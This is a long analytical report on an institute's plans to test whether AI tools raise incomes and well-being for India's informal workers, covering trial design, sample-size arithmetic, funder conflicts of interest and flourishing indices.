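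A person who can't read has further problems that better speech recognition alone won't solve. Many assistants display the user's speech as text, which lets most users catch mistakes. Samar can't read the text, so the assistant has to repeat his words aloud and wait for him to confirm them. Long answers are harder to use by ear because he can't skim them or easily go back to an earlier step. He may also get stuck before the conversation starts, at a password, a consent form or a code in a text message. If the tool writes an English description of his furniture, he can't tell whether it promises customers something he can't deliver.

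Designers can fix much of this with today's models, so IHF is partly right that capability is no longer the obstacle. But the work takes longer in languages with few recordings. NITI Aayog expected language models to cover all 22 of India's officially scheduled languages by 2026, though these don't include Bhojpuri, which has tens of millions of speakers.

### Do information gatekeepers keep workers poor?

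IHF presumably uses "information gatekeepers" to mean people who profit because workers don't know prices, rules or buyers. Economists have tested the idea in India with earlier technologies, and Robert Jensen's *The Digital Provide* (2007) reports the best-known success. Jensen followed 300 sardine-fishing boats in northern Kerala from 1996 to 2001, while mobile phone coverage spread along the coast one region at a time. Before phones, crews nearly always sold at their home beach. On some mornings, one beach had more fish than buyers and crews threw their catch away, while buyers a few kilometres away left without any fish.

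Once crews had phone coverage, they called ahead from the sea, and about a third of them sold away from home. Prices on different beaches moved much closer together. Waste, which had been 5–8% of the catch, almost disappeared. Fishers' profits rose by about 8% on average, and consumers paid about 4% less. Both groups could gain because fish that would otherwise have rotted was now sold.

Aparajita Goyal's *Information, Direct Access to Farmers, and Rural Market Performance in Central India* (2010) covers soybeans in Madhya Pradesh. From October 2000, ITC, a large company, set up village internet kiosks that showed farmers wholesale market prices and the price ITC itself would pay. It also opened warehouses where farmers could sell to it directly. Prices in nearby wholesale markets rose by 1–3% after the kiosks arrived, and farmers planted more soy. Such a small rise can still matter, because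 a farmer who spends 70% of his revenue on costs makes nearly 7% more profit when his price goes up by 2%.

The kiosks gave farmers both information and a new buyer, so Goyal's result doesn't show that information alone would have been enough. Marcel Fafchamps and Bart Minten came closer to testing that in *Impact of SMS-Based Agricultural Information on Indian Farmers* (2012). In a trial covering 100 villages in Maharashtra, they offered farmers in randomly chosen villages a free year of Reuters Market Light, a commercial service that sent crop prices, weather forecasts and advice by text message. Farmers said the messages had influenced their decisions, and a few changed where they sold. But the researchers found no significant effect on the prices farmers received, the value they added to their crops or their losses in rainstorms.

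Price information is useful if the seller can act on it. A Kerala crew with a fresh catch could, because it was already in a boat and within reach of several beaches with many buyers. A farmer with half a tonne of onions has to hire a vehicle, which may cost as much as he would gain from a better price. If he already sells at a busy auction, he may learn little new. *Asymmetric Information and Middleman Margins* (2018), by Mitra, Mookherjee and colleagues, describes another obstacle. Potato farmers in West Bengal could not sell directly in wholesale markets, so they relied on local traders who earned large margins. When the researchers told farmers the wholesale price, the average price the farmers received did not rise.

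Debt can have the same effect. Suppose a trader pays a farmer 40 rupees a kilo when the price in town is 46. Transport costs 4 rupees a kilo, so by going to town the farmer would make an extra 1,000 rupees on 500 kilos. But the same trader lent him 20,000 rupees at planting time, without interest, on condition that he sell to him. Borrowing that money elsewhere at 3% a month for four months would cost 2,400 rupees. The farmer does better by staying with the trader, even if an AI assistant tells him the exact price in town every morning. (These figures are invented.)

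The word "gatekeeper" covers people with different sources of power. A trader may supply credit, transport and a guaranteed sale as well as information, but an app replaces only the information. Someone who charges Samar to fill in a government form offers little beyond that service, so a good voice assistant could replace that person almost completely. IHF's theory therefore fits form-fillers, translators and catalogue designers better than it fits crop traders.

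### When credit, land or demand matters more

According to NITI Aayog, farming accounts for 46–48% of informal workers, construction for 15–17%, shops and food services for 6–8%, and artisans for 2–4%. IHF's claim is strongest for artisans and shopkeepers who have their own phones and could serve more customers if they could reach them. Artisans and workers in shops and food services together make up about a tenth of informal workers. The claim also applies to some farmers, especially those who can afford to act on advice and have a choice of buyers.

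For many other farmers, lack of credit is the bigger obstacle. Lack of money or supplies was a common reason for ignoring AI advice in the survey Collis and colleagues reported. Even a farmer with cash gains little if she has little land. The average Indian farm was a little over one hectare in the 2015–16 agricultural census. If a farmer earns 40,000 rupees a hectare each year and good advice adds a tenth, she gains 4,000 rupees on one hectare but only 1,000 on a quarter of a hectare. Farm labourers who own no land may gain nothing, because the extra harvest belongs to the farmer they work for.

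How much work labourers and construction workers get depends mainly on how many people want to hire them. Ahmed and colleagues find that manufacturing and construction have added workers since 2018, but too few to draw large numbers of people out of farming. An app that matches masons with building sites could save them days of searching and help migrants avoid exploitative middlemen. But if the number of sites stays the same, masons who find work sooner may leave others waiting longer.

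*Some thoughts on the likely impact of AI in countries like India*, a post on the blog urbanomics, raises a much broader objection. It argues that most of what Indians make and buy depends on materials, land, energy and transport, whose costs AI can barely reduce. It adds that twenty years of digital tools for farming, schools and clinics have produced essentially no measurable transformation in any district. That record is discouraging, but IHF could reply that those tools failed because nobody did the slow work of getting people to use them. District averages can also hide real gains for the people who used a tool, such as the farmers in Bihar whose profits rose after they watched Digital Green's videos. The argument about physical costs is harder to answer for goods that are mostly raw material than for services where much of the work is finding a customer.

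Even if AI reaches informal workers, it may not protect those whose customers can use the same tool. In *What India's AI Moment Must Learn from Its Own Past*, Shrivastava (2025) describes his father's photography studio in Seoni, a small town in Madhya Pradesh. His father did well in the early 1990s with equipment that few people there had. Later, cameras became cheap and editing software became easy to use, and nothing set him apart any more. Shrivastava thinks AI could have helped his father edit pictures and track stock, but it would not have given his neighbours a reason to pay for photographs they could take themselves.

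## How can the Livelihoods Lab find out what works, and will its findings be credible?

The Livelihoods Lab could produce credible evidence if it compares workers who get an AI tool with similar workers who don't, includes enough of both, and lets outsiders check the results. According to the Rockefeller Foundation's launch release, *As World Leaders Gather at the UN*, workers will help design the demonstrations, which will take place in real organisations, and IHF will publish every finding "as an open public good regardless of outcome". The foundation's description of the lab doesn't mention comparison groups, sample sizes or measures of success.

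It is also unclear what would count as a "real organisation" for people who work alone. IHF could reach them through a cooperative, a lender, a charity or a self-help group, but the most isolated workers belong to none of these.

### What a demonstration can show

In a demonstration, people use a tool in their ordinary work while others observe. This is a good way to find practical problems, such as an app that fails when the signal drops or a tool that requires three trainer visits per user. Sometimes a demonstration is also enough to show whether the tool helps. If a carpenter who could never complete a government form by himself completes one by talking to his phone, we can conclude that the tool helped him without using a comparison group.

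Incomes are harder to interpret because they rise and fall even without a new project. The Indian Express' *Welfare for all* (2026), an opinion piece, credits Saagu Baagu, an AI-led project in the state of Telangana, with doubling chilli farmers' earnings. The article attributes the increase to bigger harvests, less spending on pesticide and fertiliser, and higher sale prices, but doesn't report what other chilli farmers earned at the time. If a farmer spends 80,000 rupees on a crop that sells for 100,000, a 20% rise in the market price would double his profit from 20,000 to 40,000 rupees without AI. The project may well have raised earnings, but a before-and-after figure can't show by how much.

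In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the tool, so a change in chilli prices affects people with and without it alike. Any difference between the two groups at the end comes from the tool or from luck, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference luck would plausibly produce. A trial is less useful for learning why a tool failed, and its average result can obscure the fact that some people lost money, as in Kenya. IHF could get the benefits of both methods by drawing lots for places in its demonstrations.

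The foundation writes in the headline of its release that IHF "Sets Out To Prove AI Can Create Opportunity". A single success would prove that, but a state government considering paying for a tool needs to know how often it helps, by how much, and whether the same money would do more good as cash. The government may learn more from failed demonstrations than from successful ones, because the lab's hosts will be keen and its trainers attentive, so a tool that fails there will probably fail elsewhere.

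In *Harnessing AI for Good Requires a Systems Approach*, Innovations for Poverty Action, a research group that runs trials in poorer countries, warns of the temptation to "chase impressive demonstrations". It recommends slower work, such as designing tools with the people who will use them and fitting the tools into existing routines.

### From a worker's problem to a published result

The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, brought together 30 experts in computer science, economics, gender studies and development, who agreed on a common way to test AI in poorer countries. Their *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook*, published in April 2026, tries to fix a split in the field. Technology teams check that a product works but overlook its effect on people's lives, while economists measure that effect but neglect the technology.

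The playbook has four levels, which the Center for Global Development illustrates with Digital Green's Farmer.Chat. The table applies them to the tailor's listing tool.

| Level | Question | For a tailor's listing tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the model perform well? | Are its descriptions of garments accurate in Hindi and English? |
| 2 | Does the product engage users? | Do most tailors still use it after two months? |
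| 3 | Do users change what they do? | Do they sell to new customers, or stop using a trader? |
| 4 | Do their lives improve? | Do they make more profit? |

If the lab wants to help women tailors in small towns, it should begin by asking them what limits their earnings. If they care more about customers who pay late than about online listings, the lab should test a tool that sends payment reminders. According to J-PAL, the most promising results come from designers who pay close attention to users, local conditions and a theory of change (an account of each step by which the tool is supposed to help). The tailors who help design the tool should stay out of the trial, because they will understand it and like it better than other tailors would.

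The lab should then test the tool with a few dozen women to check that it works and that they keep using it. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, which sets out an earlier version of the four levels, asks funders to match their demands to a product's stage and not require impact evaluations too early. *Bringing implementation science to AI*, by IDinsight, a research firm that evaluates development programmes, would add process evaluations, which check how a service reaches people. In the Tanzanian trial, for example, a poor result could reflect the awkward phone menu more than the AI assistant.

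Before the trial starts, the lab should publicly register one main outcome, such as monthly profit a year later. If a trial of a useless tool measures 20 unrelated outcomes, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one looks statistically significant. IHF could publish all 20 results, as it has promised, and still emphasize one that looks significant only by chance. It should also register any plan to look separately at women who start out with low profits, since the Kenyan assistant seems to have hurt that group.

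Next the lab assigns the tool by lottery. It can draw individual tailors if one tailor's tool doesn't affect the others, or whole villages or towns if it does. The women who miss out can get the tool after the final survey, which makes the lottery fairer and gives them a reason to keep answering questions.

The lab also has to find everyone again, including those who gave up. Suppose 20 out of 100 women with the tool go out of business and stop answering the phone, while the other 80 make 11,000 rupees a month. If everyone in the comparison group answers and makes 10,000 on average, the tool seems to have raised profits by 10%. But if the missing women make nothing, the true average with the tool is 8,800 rupees, which is 12% lower than in the comparison group.

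Finally, the lab publishes the result, the anonymised data and the original plan, so outsiders can check whether the main outcome in the report is the one the lab chose at the start.

### How many people a trial needs

Profits vary so much from one small business to the next that a trial needs a lot of people to detect a modest gain. Suppose tailors make 10,000 rupees a month on average, with a standard deviation of 10,000, and the lab wants to detect a gain of 10%, or 1,000 rupees.

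If there are n women in each group, the gap between the two averages has a standard error of 10,000 × √(2/n), which measures how far luck alone typically moves it. By convention, researchers call a gap significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Luck produces a gap that large only 5% of the time if the tool does nothing. To have an 80% chance of passing this threshold (known as 80% power), the true gain has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. The gain must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors, the same 2.8 as in the formula for the trials in Africa and Asia. With both the gain and the standard deviation as shares of average profit, solving for n gives:

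n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570 women in each group

If the lab draws lots by village, it needs a larger sample. Neighbours share the same weather, roads and customers, so the twentieth interview in a village adds less information than the first. If the lab interviews 20 women per village and the intra-village correlation is 0.05, meaning that differences between villages account for 5% of the variation in profits, the sample must be 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.95, times as large. That makes about 3,060 women in each group, or about 6,120 in total, across 306 villages. Interviewing only 10 women per village would reduce the total to about 4,550 but require roughly 455 villages, and reaching a new village usually costs more than interviewing another person in the same one.

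| Design | Women in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% gain, lots drawn by person | 1,570 |
| 10% gain, lots drawn by village | 3,060 |
| 20% gain, lots drawn by person | 390 |
| 10% gain for users, but only half use the tool, lots drawn by person | 6,270 |
| 10% gain, lots drawn by person, one survey before and four after | 610 |

The fourth row is a good reason to follow J-PAL's advice about premature evaluations. If only half the women use the tool and the rest gain nothing, the average gain falls to 5%. Halving the gain quadruples the sample, so a few months spent on making the tool easier to use could save thousands of interviews. The last row shows the value of asking the same women several times, because a single month's profit is a noisy measure of how a business is doing. (It assumes a correlation of 0.4 between one woman's profits in any two surveys.)

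A small trial can mislead even if the lab runs it honestly. With 320 people in each group, about the size of the Kenyan trial, and a single survey, the lab would detect a true 10% gain only about one time in four. The measured difference between the groups would have to exceed 15.5% to be statistically significant, so whenever the lab detected the gain, it would overstate it by at least half.

This makes IHF's promise to publish everything more valuable. Suppose it runs 20 trials of that size, and every tool raises profits by 10%. About five trials will show gains above 15%, and about 15 will show no significant effect. If IHF published only the five successes, readers would think that AI raises profits by more than 15% when it works. If it publishes all 20, anyone can average them and get close to the true 10%. Any five of these trials together would have 1,600 people per group, which is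 enough, provided that they measure profit in the same way and the tools are similar enough for an average to be meaningful.

GAME's nearly 100,000 women-owned micro-enterprises are enough for a proper trial. If GAME offered its AI tools to a random half of the next 3,140 women now and to the other half a year later, it could test for a 10% gain in profits. Since Venkatesan founded both GAME and IHF, someone else should run the analysis.

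### How a careful trial could still mislead

A tool may help its users by taking customers from their rivals. Suppose a town has 100 tailors who each sell 10 garments a week at a margin of 100 rupees per garment. The lab gives 50 of them the tool, and they now sell 12 each, but all the extra sales come from the other 50, who now sell 8. A trial comparing the two groups would find weekly earnings of 1,200 rupees against 800 and report a gain of 50%, though the town's tailors together earn the same as before. If the trial covers only a few tailors and most of those who lose sales are outside it, it will report a gain of about 20%, which is closer to the users' real gain but omits most of the other tailors' losses.

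To catch this, the lab should randomly decide whether none, a quarter or three-quarters of the tailors in each town get the tool. If tailors without the tool earn less in the three-quarters towns than in the towns where nobody has it, the users are taking their customers. Comparing the towns would also show whether prices fall once many tailors have the tool. This works only if the towns are separate markets. For tailors who sell online nationwide, the lab would also need the marketplace's total sales figures to see whether the tool brings in new buyers.

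Novelty can also inflate results, because people may try harder with a new tool, especially when researchers keep visiting. The lab could give the comparison group something new too, as in the Indonesian trial, where some firms get ordinary business software. It should also survey everyone again at least six months after the trainers leave. A late survey can also show the benefits of tools that take months to learn, which can look useless in the first few weeks.

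The most serious problem for a lab that works inside organisations may be that its partners are volunteers. A company that volunteers for a demonstration of people working with AI has probably already decided to keep its people. Choosing at random which of its employees get the tool would show what the tool does there, but the results might be a poor guide to what happens at a company that wants to use the same tool to cut its staff. IHF could list suitable employers or cooperatives, approach them in random order, and publish how many refused and why. It could pay reluctant ones to take part. It should also interview workers away from their managers, since employees may not feel free to criticise or refuse to join a project their boss has welcomed.

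The last difficulty is that AI models improve quickly. By the time most people read the Kenyan results, companies had released much better models than the one in the trial. *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector*, by the Agency Fund, one of the organisations behind the playbook, therefore treats evaluation as a rapid, continuing cycle in which a team releases, adapts and improves a tool.

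IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* agrees about the cycle but defends the slow trial. IDinsight would run a full evaluation of a product's impact once the product works as it should, which it notes is earlier than J-PAL and its partners had proposed. As the product changes, the team would run A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at random, and where necessary use proxy outcomes that are quicker to measure. The team would run another full evaluation when the product, its users or the world had changed enough.

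A lab that evaluates early may reject a tool that a few more months of work would have made useful, while one that waits may spend those months perfecting a tool that people enjoy but that never raises their incomes. An A/B test wouldn't reveal that the tool doesn't raise incomes, because it compares two versions of the tool and has no group without it. Proxies can fail in a similar way. A lab that had judged the Gujarat phone service by farmers' practices instead of their profits would have declared it a success.

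IDinsight's order seems better for IHF, at least for tools that already have many users, as GAME's do. The lab could also study questions that will still matter when the model changes, such as whether owners do better with a human coach or with a tool that refuses to advise on prices. It can let a tool update during a trial, as long as it records each change and reports the result as the effect of a service that is kept up to date.

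### Can IHF afford to publish bad news?

Publishing its failures will be harder for IHF than promising to, because it has several reasons to want AI to succeed.

One is its founder's optimism. In August 2026, a month before the launch, Venkatesan's *Entrepreneurs on Indian streets are the future of AI* described a small entrepreneur who asks AI to analyse her sales, map her competitors and draft a loan application. This is an open-ended adviser, like the one that produced no average gain in Kenya. He did call existing examples, such as Farmer.Chat, "early" and "narrow". The same month, he argued in *Participation is India's problem, not growth* that philanthropy should bear the risk of testing what does not yet work, including AI for informal workers, so that government can scale what is proven. Anyone who holds that view should expect many of the tests to fail.

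Advocacy adds to the pressure. According to the release, IHF will "push what works into policy and practice". If it persuades a ministry to adopt a tool and a later trial shows no benefit, both would be embarrassed. The people who recommended the tool would have to admit their mistake and then ask the ministry to trust their next recommendation.

Venkatesan also has close ties to one of his funders, the Rockefeller Foundation. He became a trustee in 2014, according to *Ravi Venkatesan*, an old profile on the foundation's site that still describes him as a trustee. He no longer is one, since the foundation's *Board of Trustees* page doesn't list him. That page is current enough to include David Beasley, whose appointment from June the foundation announced in May (Rockefeller Foundation, 2026).

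But Venkatesan still has ties to the Rockefeller Foundation. He chairs the Global Energy Alliance for People and Planet, according to the alliance's *Ravi Venkatesan*, and the foundation calls the alliance the largest single investment in its 113-year history (Rockefeller Foundation, 2026). Govind Iyer, a current trustee of the foundation, chairs Social Venture Partners India (Rockefeller Foundation, *Govind Iyer*), a network of philanthropists that Venkatesan founded.

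There is no sign that any of this was improper, and foundations often give money to people they know and trust. But it is awkward to tell a friend that a project he paid for has failed, and for the friend to stop paying. On the other hand, a funder who trusts the founder may be patient when early results disappoint, whereas a stranger might demand success within a year.

The Rockefeller Foundation has an interest in good results because it runs a programme to turn AI into practical applications, which *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Development* describes. But it could use honest evidence about AI's harms as well as its benefits, because it is also trying to help Americans find and keep good jobs in the face of AI and automation. In October it announced a coalition of more than 20 foundations for that purpose, and its *All In for Jobs Aims To Mobilize $1 Billion* (2026) reports that the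 partners have committed over $800 million.

The link to Schmidt Philanthropies raises a different concern. Eric Schmidt made his fortune at Google, which sells AI, and investors in AI companies gain when more people use it, whether or not those people earn more. A null result from a few thousand Indian tailors would hardly affect the value of any AI company, but a finding that AI tools eliminate jobs or weaken workers' bargaining power, followed by a campaign to regulate the tools, might matter more to such investors. IHF's choice of topics therefore deserves as much scrutiny as its results, because a lab could publish every finding and still never study the companies that are replacing people.

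By the standards of the field, though, IHF's funders are fairly distant from the AI industry. The closest comparison is the Thrive Lab, which the business school Insead launched in Singapore in October to study how AI affects learning, work and relationships. *Insead gets $3.8 million Google backing for new lab* (Low, 2026) reports that the lab received US$3 million from Google's philanthropic arm and its AI research unit, Google DeepMind. That is a more direct link to an AI company than IHF's, but Insead disclosed how much it received and IHF has not.

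J-PAL's programme for testing AI against poverty also takes money from Google.org and has an agreement with Amazon, alongside British, Canadian and charitable support, according to MIT SHASS's *New J-PAL research and policy initiative to test and scale AI innovations*. J-PAL has a record of reporting disappointing results, including the Kenyan text messages that had no effect in their second season. IHF has no results yet. J-PAL (2025) also announced a model with more public money, the £2.75 million AI Evidence Alliance, whose partners include the British foreign ministry and Canada's development research centre.

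IHF's budget limits what the lab can find out. If an interview costs $20 (an invented but plausible figure), surveying 6,120 women before and after a trial costs about $245,000, excluding staff, training and the tool itself. A lab with $3 million could run a few trials of that size, while one with $300,000 could afford little beyond small demonstrations.

Aneja's reputation is the best reason to expect candour from the lab. It rests on her research into technology's effects on society, and burying a bad result would damage it. But one person's reputation is a weak safeguard, because the institute may continue after she leaves.

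IHF could make its findings more credible at little cost. It could publish its grant agreements, including the amounts and a clause that bars funders from vetoing or delaying results. It could ask its founder and funders to declare any stakes in the companies whose tools it tests. An outside team, chosen by someone other than IHF, could analyse the main outcome of each large trial and of every trial of a tool from GAME. IHF's policy staff could wait for that analysis before recommending a tool to any government.

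It should also list every demonstration publicly before it begins, with the main outcome to be measured and a date for the results. The promise to publish every finding may not cover a project that a host company stops halfway, because the project may never produce anything IHF would call a finding. With a public list, outsiders could see which demonstrations had not reported results and ask about them.

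## How can changes in workers' lives be tracked and put into an index?

IHF will have to interview the same informal workers repeatedly to learn how AI changes their lives. India's existing records either leave out most of these workers or don't show whether AI contributed to a change. An index can summarise what the workers report, as long as IHF publishes their incomes alongside it.

IHF's AI and Jobs Observatory is supposed to track changes in workers' lives and produce the index. The Rockefeller Foundation has not announced how many workers the observatory will follow, how often it will contact them or what it will ask. Roy and Das Sarma (2025) wrote *India's fragmented landscape of AI regulation and governance* for an existing observatory of AI and work, whose India tracker collects policy documents. IHF proposes to follow people, which is slower and costs much more.

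### What existing records can show

Nagraj runs a small grocery shop in a Bengaluru market. Instawork, a San Francisco company, pays him to wear a head-mounted camera while he serves customers, and the recordings help train robots. He has no written contract. The News Minute's *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* reports that he had worn the camera for five days and been paid for two. AI has clearly entered his working life, so his case is a fair test of the sources an observatory could use.

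The Periodic Labour Force Survey is the official source on who works in India. The statistics ministry, MoSPI, redesigned it in January 2025, and interviewers now visit each chosen household once a month for four months. Rural households used to get only one visit. The sample also grew to about 270,000 households, enough for estimates by district, according to NCAER's *Inside the new Periodic Labour Force Survey*.

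The survey covers informal workers well. MoSPI's *Monthly Bulletin, PLFS November, 2025* (2025) explains that its main monthly figures are the share of people in the labour force, the share working and the unemployment rate. By these measures, a tailor who loses half her orders still counts as working. Interviewers also ask self-employed people what they earned in the past 30 days, which is more useful for tracking changes in their lives. But they visit each person for only four months, which is too short to follow someone through a change in technology. A wheat farmer whom they visit from January to April will seem to prosper because he sells his harvest in April, and nobody returns the next April to compare.

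The definition of work matters too. Policy Circle's *PLFS 2025* points out that the official survey counts people who do unpaid work as employed, while the private research company CMIE counts only those who earn. Labour force participation is 50–55% in the official survey and 40–45% in CMIE's. If an AI tool took over the accounts that a weaver's wife keeps for him without pay, the official survey could record one fewer worker, but CMIE's would show no change.

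Payroll data come from the Employees' Provident Fund Organisation, which runs a compulsory retirement-savings scheme, mainly for firms with at least 20 employees. Every month it publishes how many people joined, left and rejoined. These figures could give an early sign that fewer young people are getting formal jobs, but they leave out nearly all informal workers. They can also overstate job growth. If a workshop with 19 employees hires one more and registers, the scheme gains 20 members although only one job is new.

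Job advertisements show what employers want, often within weeks, and list the skills and sometimes the pay. But they don't cover self-employed workers, such as some tailors, or jobs filled without advertising. Builders usually find masons by asking around, for example, and Instawork found its recruits by walking through the market.

AI companies know better than anyone what people do with their models. Their data could show, for example, that more people are asking about crop disease in Marathi, but not whether the crop survived. The company may not know who was asking either, since a farmer's son may type the question for him. If a woman uses a tool that GAME provides through WhatsApp, the AI company may see only the traffic of whoever built the tool. Each company also sees only its own customers.

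Probably none of these sources would show that AI had changed Nagraj's work, so an interviewer would have to ask him. The labour force survey would count him as a shopkeeper before and after, the payroll and job-advert data would miss him, and he wasn't using a chatbot.

### Why exposure to AI isn't harm

When researchers lack data on how AI has affected jobs, they often estimate which jobs it could affect. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023) counts a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. An occupation's exposure depends on how many of its tasks meet that test. Eleni Papagiannaki of IFOW, a British institute that studies the future of work, reviewed two decades of such methods. She describes a shift from rating whole occupations to rating tasks, with language models now making some of the predictions.

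Halving the time a task takes can help or harm the person who does it. The exposure score doesn't account for whether anyone has bought the tool, how much demand would grow if prices fell, or who would keep the savings. In Mishra and colleagues' survey of IT companies, the most exposed occupations were the ones in growing demand.

Workers with low exposure scores can still lose earnings. If the tailor from the earlier example spends 5 of her 50 working hours a week on listings and messages, and AI could speed up only those tasks, her exposure measured by time is 10%. Yet her earnings fell by 20% once her rivals had the listing tool and it brought in no new buyers. Exposure scores are a sensible way to choose whom to interview, but the observatory shouldn't report them as results.

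### Interviewing the same people again

Two surveys of different people can miss large changes in individual incomes. Imagine 100 tailors, half of whom make 8,000 rupees a month and half 12,000. If the split is the same a year later, two separate surveys would show no change. A panel, which is a repeated survey of the same people, might show that 30 tailors had dropped from 12,000 to 8,000 while 30 others had risen from 8,000 to 12,000. IHF could then ask whether the tailors whose incomes fell had lost customers to rivals who use AI.

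The difficulty is keeping people in the panel. The Global Flourishing Study, which Gallup conducts for researchers at Harvard and Baylor universities, has tried to follow over 200,000 people in 22 countries and Hong Kong. In 2023 its interviewers recruited 12,765 Indian adults face to face and then surveyed all but 216 of them by phone (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2025, *Survey sampling design in wave 1 of the Global Flourishing Study*). Only 49.9% answered the second annual survey (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026, *Cohort update*). The third reached more, 52.7%, because the team also invites back people who missed the second.

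The people who drop out are often those IHF most wants to hear from. Judging by the published figures, about 46% of the Indian women answered the second survey, compared with 54% of the men. Across all countries, the study kept 57% of self-employed people and 63% of employees. It kept 54% of people with eight years of schooling or less and 72% of those with 16 years or more.

At the Indian rate, IHF would need to recruit about 10,000 workers to have 5,000 who answered two surveys in a row. Statisticians can partly correct for the losses by giving more weight to people who resemble those who left. Even so, people with 16 or more years of education made up 21.0% of the study's weighted sample in the first survey and 25.7% in the second. Weighting also can't correct for the loss of tailors whose businesses failed if the remaining tailors of the same age and education are doing fine.

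IHF could keep more people in the study by calling them between surveys. The Global Flourishing Study did this in India, reaching 64% of its sample, and also offered people a gift card or phone credit worth about $5. Phone interviews are cheap, but fewer than half of rural women have their own mobile phone, so a husband may be listening when an interviewer asks his wife who decides how to spend her earnings. It would be worth interviewing at least some women in person and alone.

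### Two ideas of flourishing

At the launch, Venkatesan said AI could become "a tool for mass flourishing". *Mass Flourishing* is also the title of a 2013 book by the American economist Edmund Phelps, whose idea of flourishing centres on work. Phelps thinks people flourish when they solve problems, try new things, express themselves and grow. Income may help them, but he doesn't count it as flourishing. He argues that the great economic growth in nineteenth-century Britain and America came from ordinary people, including those with no scientific training, who kept devising new products and better ways of working. The same activity made them richer and their working lives more interesting.

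Phelps's account has clear appeal for someone who runs an alliance for mass entrepreneurship. On this account, a weaver who uses AI to invent a pattern and find buyers for it gains something that the same increase in pay for weaving the old pattern would not give her.

The other main idea is the capability approach, which the Indian economist Amartya Sen developed and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum extended. Sen distinguishes a person's functionings, which are what she does and is, from her capability, which is the range of lives she could really choose. In one of his examples, a person who is fasting and a person who is starving both go without food, but only the person fasting could eat. Similarly, two women may earn the same income sewing at home, though one turned down a job in town and the other's family forbids her to take one.

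Sen has refused to fix a list of the capabilities that matter because he thinks each society should choose them through public discussion. Nussbaum lists ten, including bodily health, practical reason (being able to form and pursue one's own idea of a good life) and control over one's environment. She wants governments to guarantee everyone at least a minimum of each.

These ideas would sometimes lead to different judgments of the same person. A tailor who could expand her business but prefers familiar work and evenings with her children has little of the challenge that Phelps prizes. Sen would see nothing wrong if the choice is hers. Another tailor, who borrows at high interest to launch a new design because she has no other way to feed her family, has plenty of challenge but little real choice.

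The four parts of IHF's planned index (agency, dignity, capability and economic security) are closer to Sen's and Nussbaum's ideas than to Phelps's. None directly covers novelty or interest in one's work. If Venkatesan wants the index to reflect Phelps's idea, IHF will need to add a question such as "Did you try a new way of doing your work last month?"

### Questions for the four dimensions

IHF has not published definitions of the four dimensions. The table gives reasonable ones, with questions or scales that other researchers have already used.

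| Dimension | Meaning | Existing question or scale |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | She can make decisions and act on goals she values | The World Values Survey asks people how much free choice and control they have over their lives, from 1 to 10 |
| Dignity | Other people treat her as someone of worth | The Gallup World Poll asks people whether others treated them with respect all day yesterday |
| Capability | She has several good options open to her | ICECAP-A, a British scale with five items, includes one on whether people can achieve and progress |
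| Economic security | She can meet her needs now and would cope with a shock | The Secure Flourish Index asks how often people worry about normal monthly living expenses |

Agency and capability are easy to confuse. A weaver may have options because she has a loom, the skill to use it and three interested buyers. But if her father-in-law decides what she makes and who gets it, she has little agency. Another weaver may make all her own decisions but have few options because she has only one buyer.

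Capability is the hardest to ask about because it concerns things that haven't happened. A concrete question would help, such as "If your main work ended, could you earn as much from something else within three months?" Questions about dignity need some rewording for the self-employed, since scales of dignity at work are usually written for people with a boss and colleagues. A street vendor's dignity may depend on how the police, wholesalers and an online marketplace's complaints desk treat her.

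For economic security, IHF could combine a question about worry with one about facts. The factual question could come from the World Bank's Global Findex survey, which asks whether people could raise a certain sum in an emergency. The worry question could come from the Secure Flourish Index, which has had more testing than most scales of its kind. *Human Flourishing in Cross Cultural Settings* (Wȩziak-Białowolska, McNeely and VanderWeele, 2019) tested it with 8,873 people in the United States, China, Sri Lanka, Cambodia and Mexico, but not India.

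Asking about each dimension separately makes sense because AI may improve one and harm another. Sushmitha, a tailor in Nagraj's market, also agreed to wear a camera. She told The News Minute that the company had said a robot might one day do her job. This "doesn't feel okay", she said, but she was getting paid for now. Her income has risen, but she is probably less confident about the future.

### What the Global Flourishing Study found for India

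The Global Flourishing Study's index is a simple average of 12 answers, each from 0 to 10. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) lists two questions each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial stability. For financial stability, people rate how often they worry about monthly expenses, and about safety, food or housing, with 10 meaning never.

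India's average was 7.43 without the two financial questions and 6.87 with them. Including them moves India from 12th to 19th among the 22 places in the first survey. The two averages imply that Indians scored only about 4.1 on the financial questions, compared with about 6.8 for Americans and 7.4 for Swedes. People who rated the rest of their lives at 7 or 8 out of 10 were often worried about paying for food and rent. India also had the widest spread of scores of any country without the financial questions, so its average describes many Indians poorly.

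VanderWeele and colleagues warn against reading their list as a ranking, because translation can affect answers and people in some cultures are quicker to choose a high number. Answers also depend on the exact question. The World Happiness Report, which covers many more countries than their list, asks people to place their lives on a ladder between the worst and best possible life. Sasikumar (2026), in *Datanomics*, reports that India came 116th of 147 countries in the latest edition, with a score of 4.5 out of 10.

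Comparisons within India avoid some of these problems. Flourishing was lowest in middle age. Married people scored 0.39 points lower than single people, the opposite of the pattern in most countries, and students scored higher than employees. Ramanan Laxminarayan of the One Health Trust suggests in Hindustan Times' *India Is Growing, But Are Indians Flourishing?* that marriage may bring heavy burdens, especially for women, and that moving from education into a tight job market may lower well-being. Both explanations are plausible, but the study compared different people at one time, so it can't show whether marrying or leaving education changed anyone's score. Students are also mostly young and single, so the gap between students and employees may partly reflect the gap between single and married people.

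In many developing countries, self-employed people reported higher flourishing than employees did, which is a reason not to assume that every informal worker would rather have a formal job. But the published results don't include a separate figure for India's informal workers, and the first survey wasn't designed to measure AI's effects. IHF could still use the data as a rough baseline, because they are open to other researchers and the Indian interviews took place in 2023, before many informal workers had used AI.

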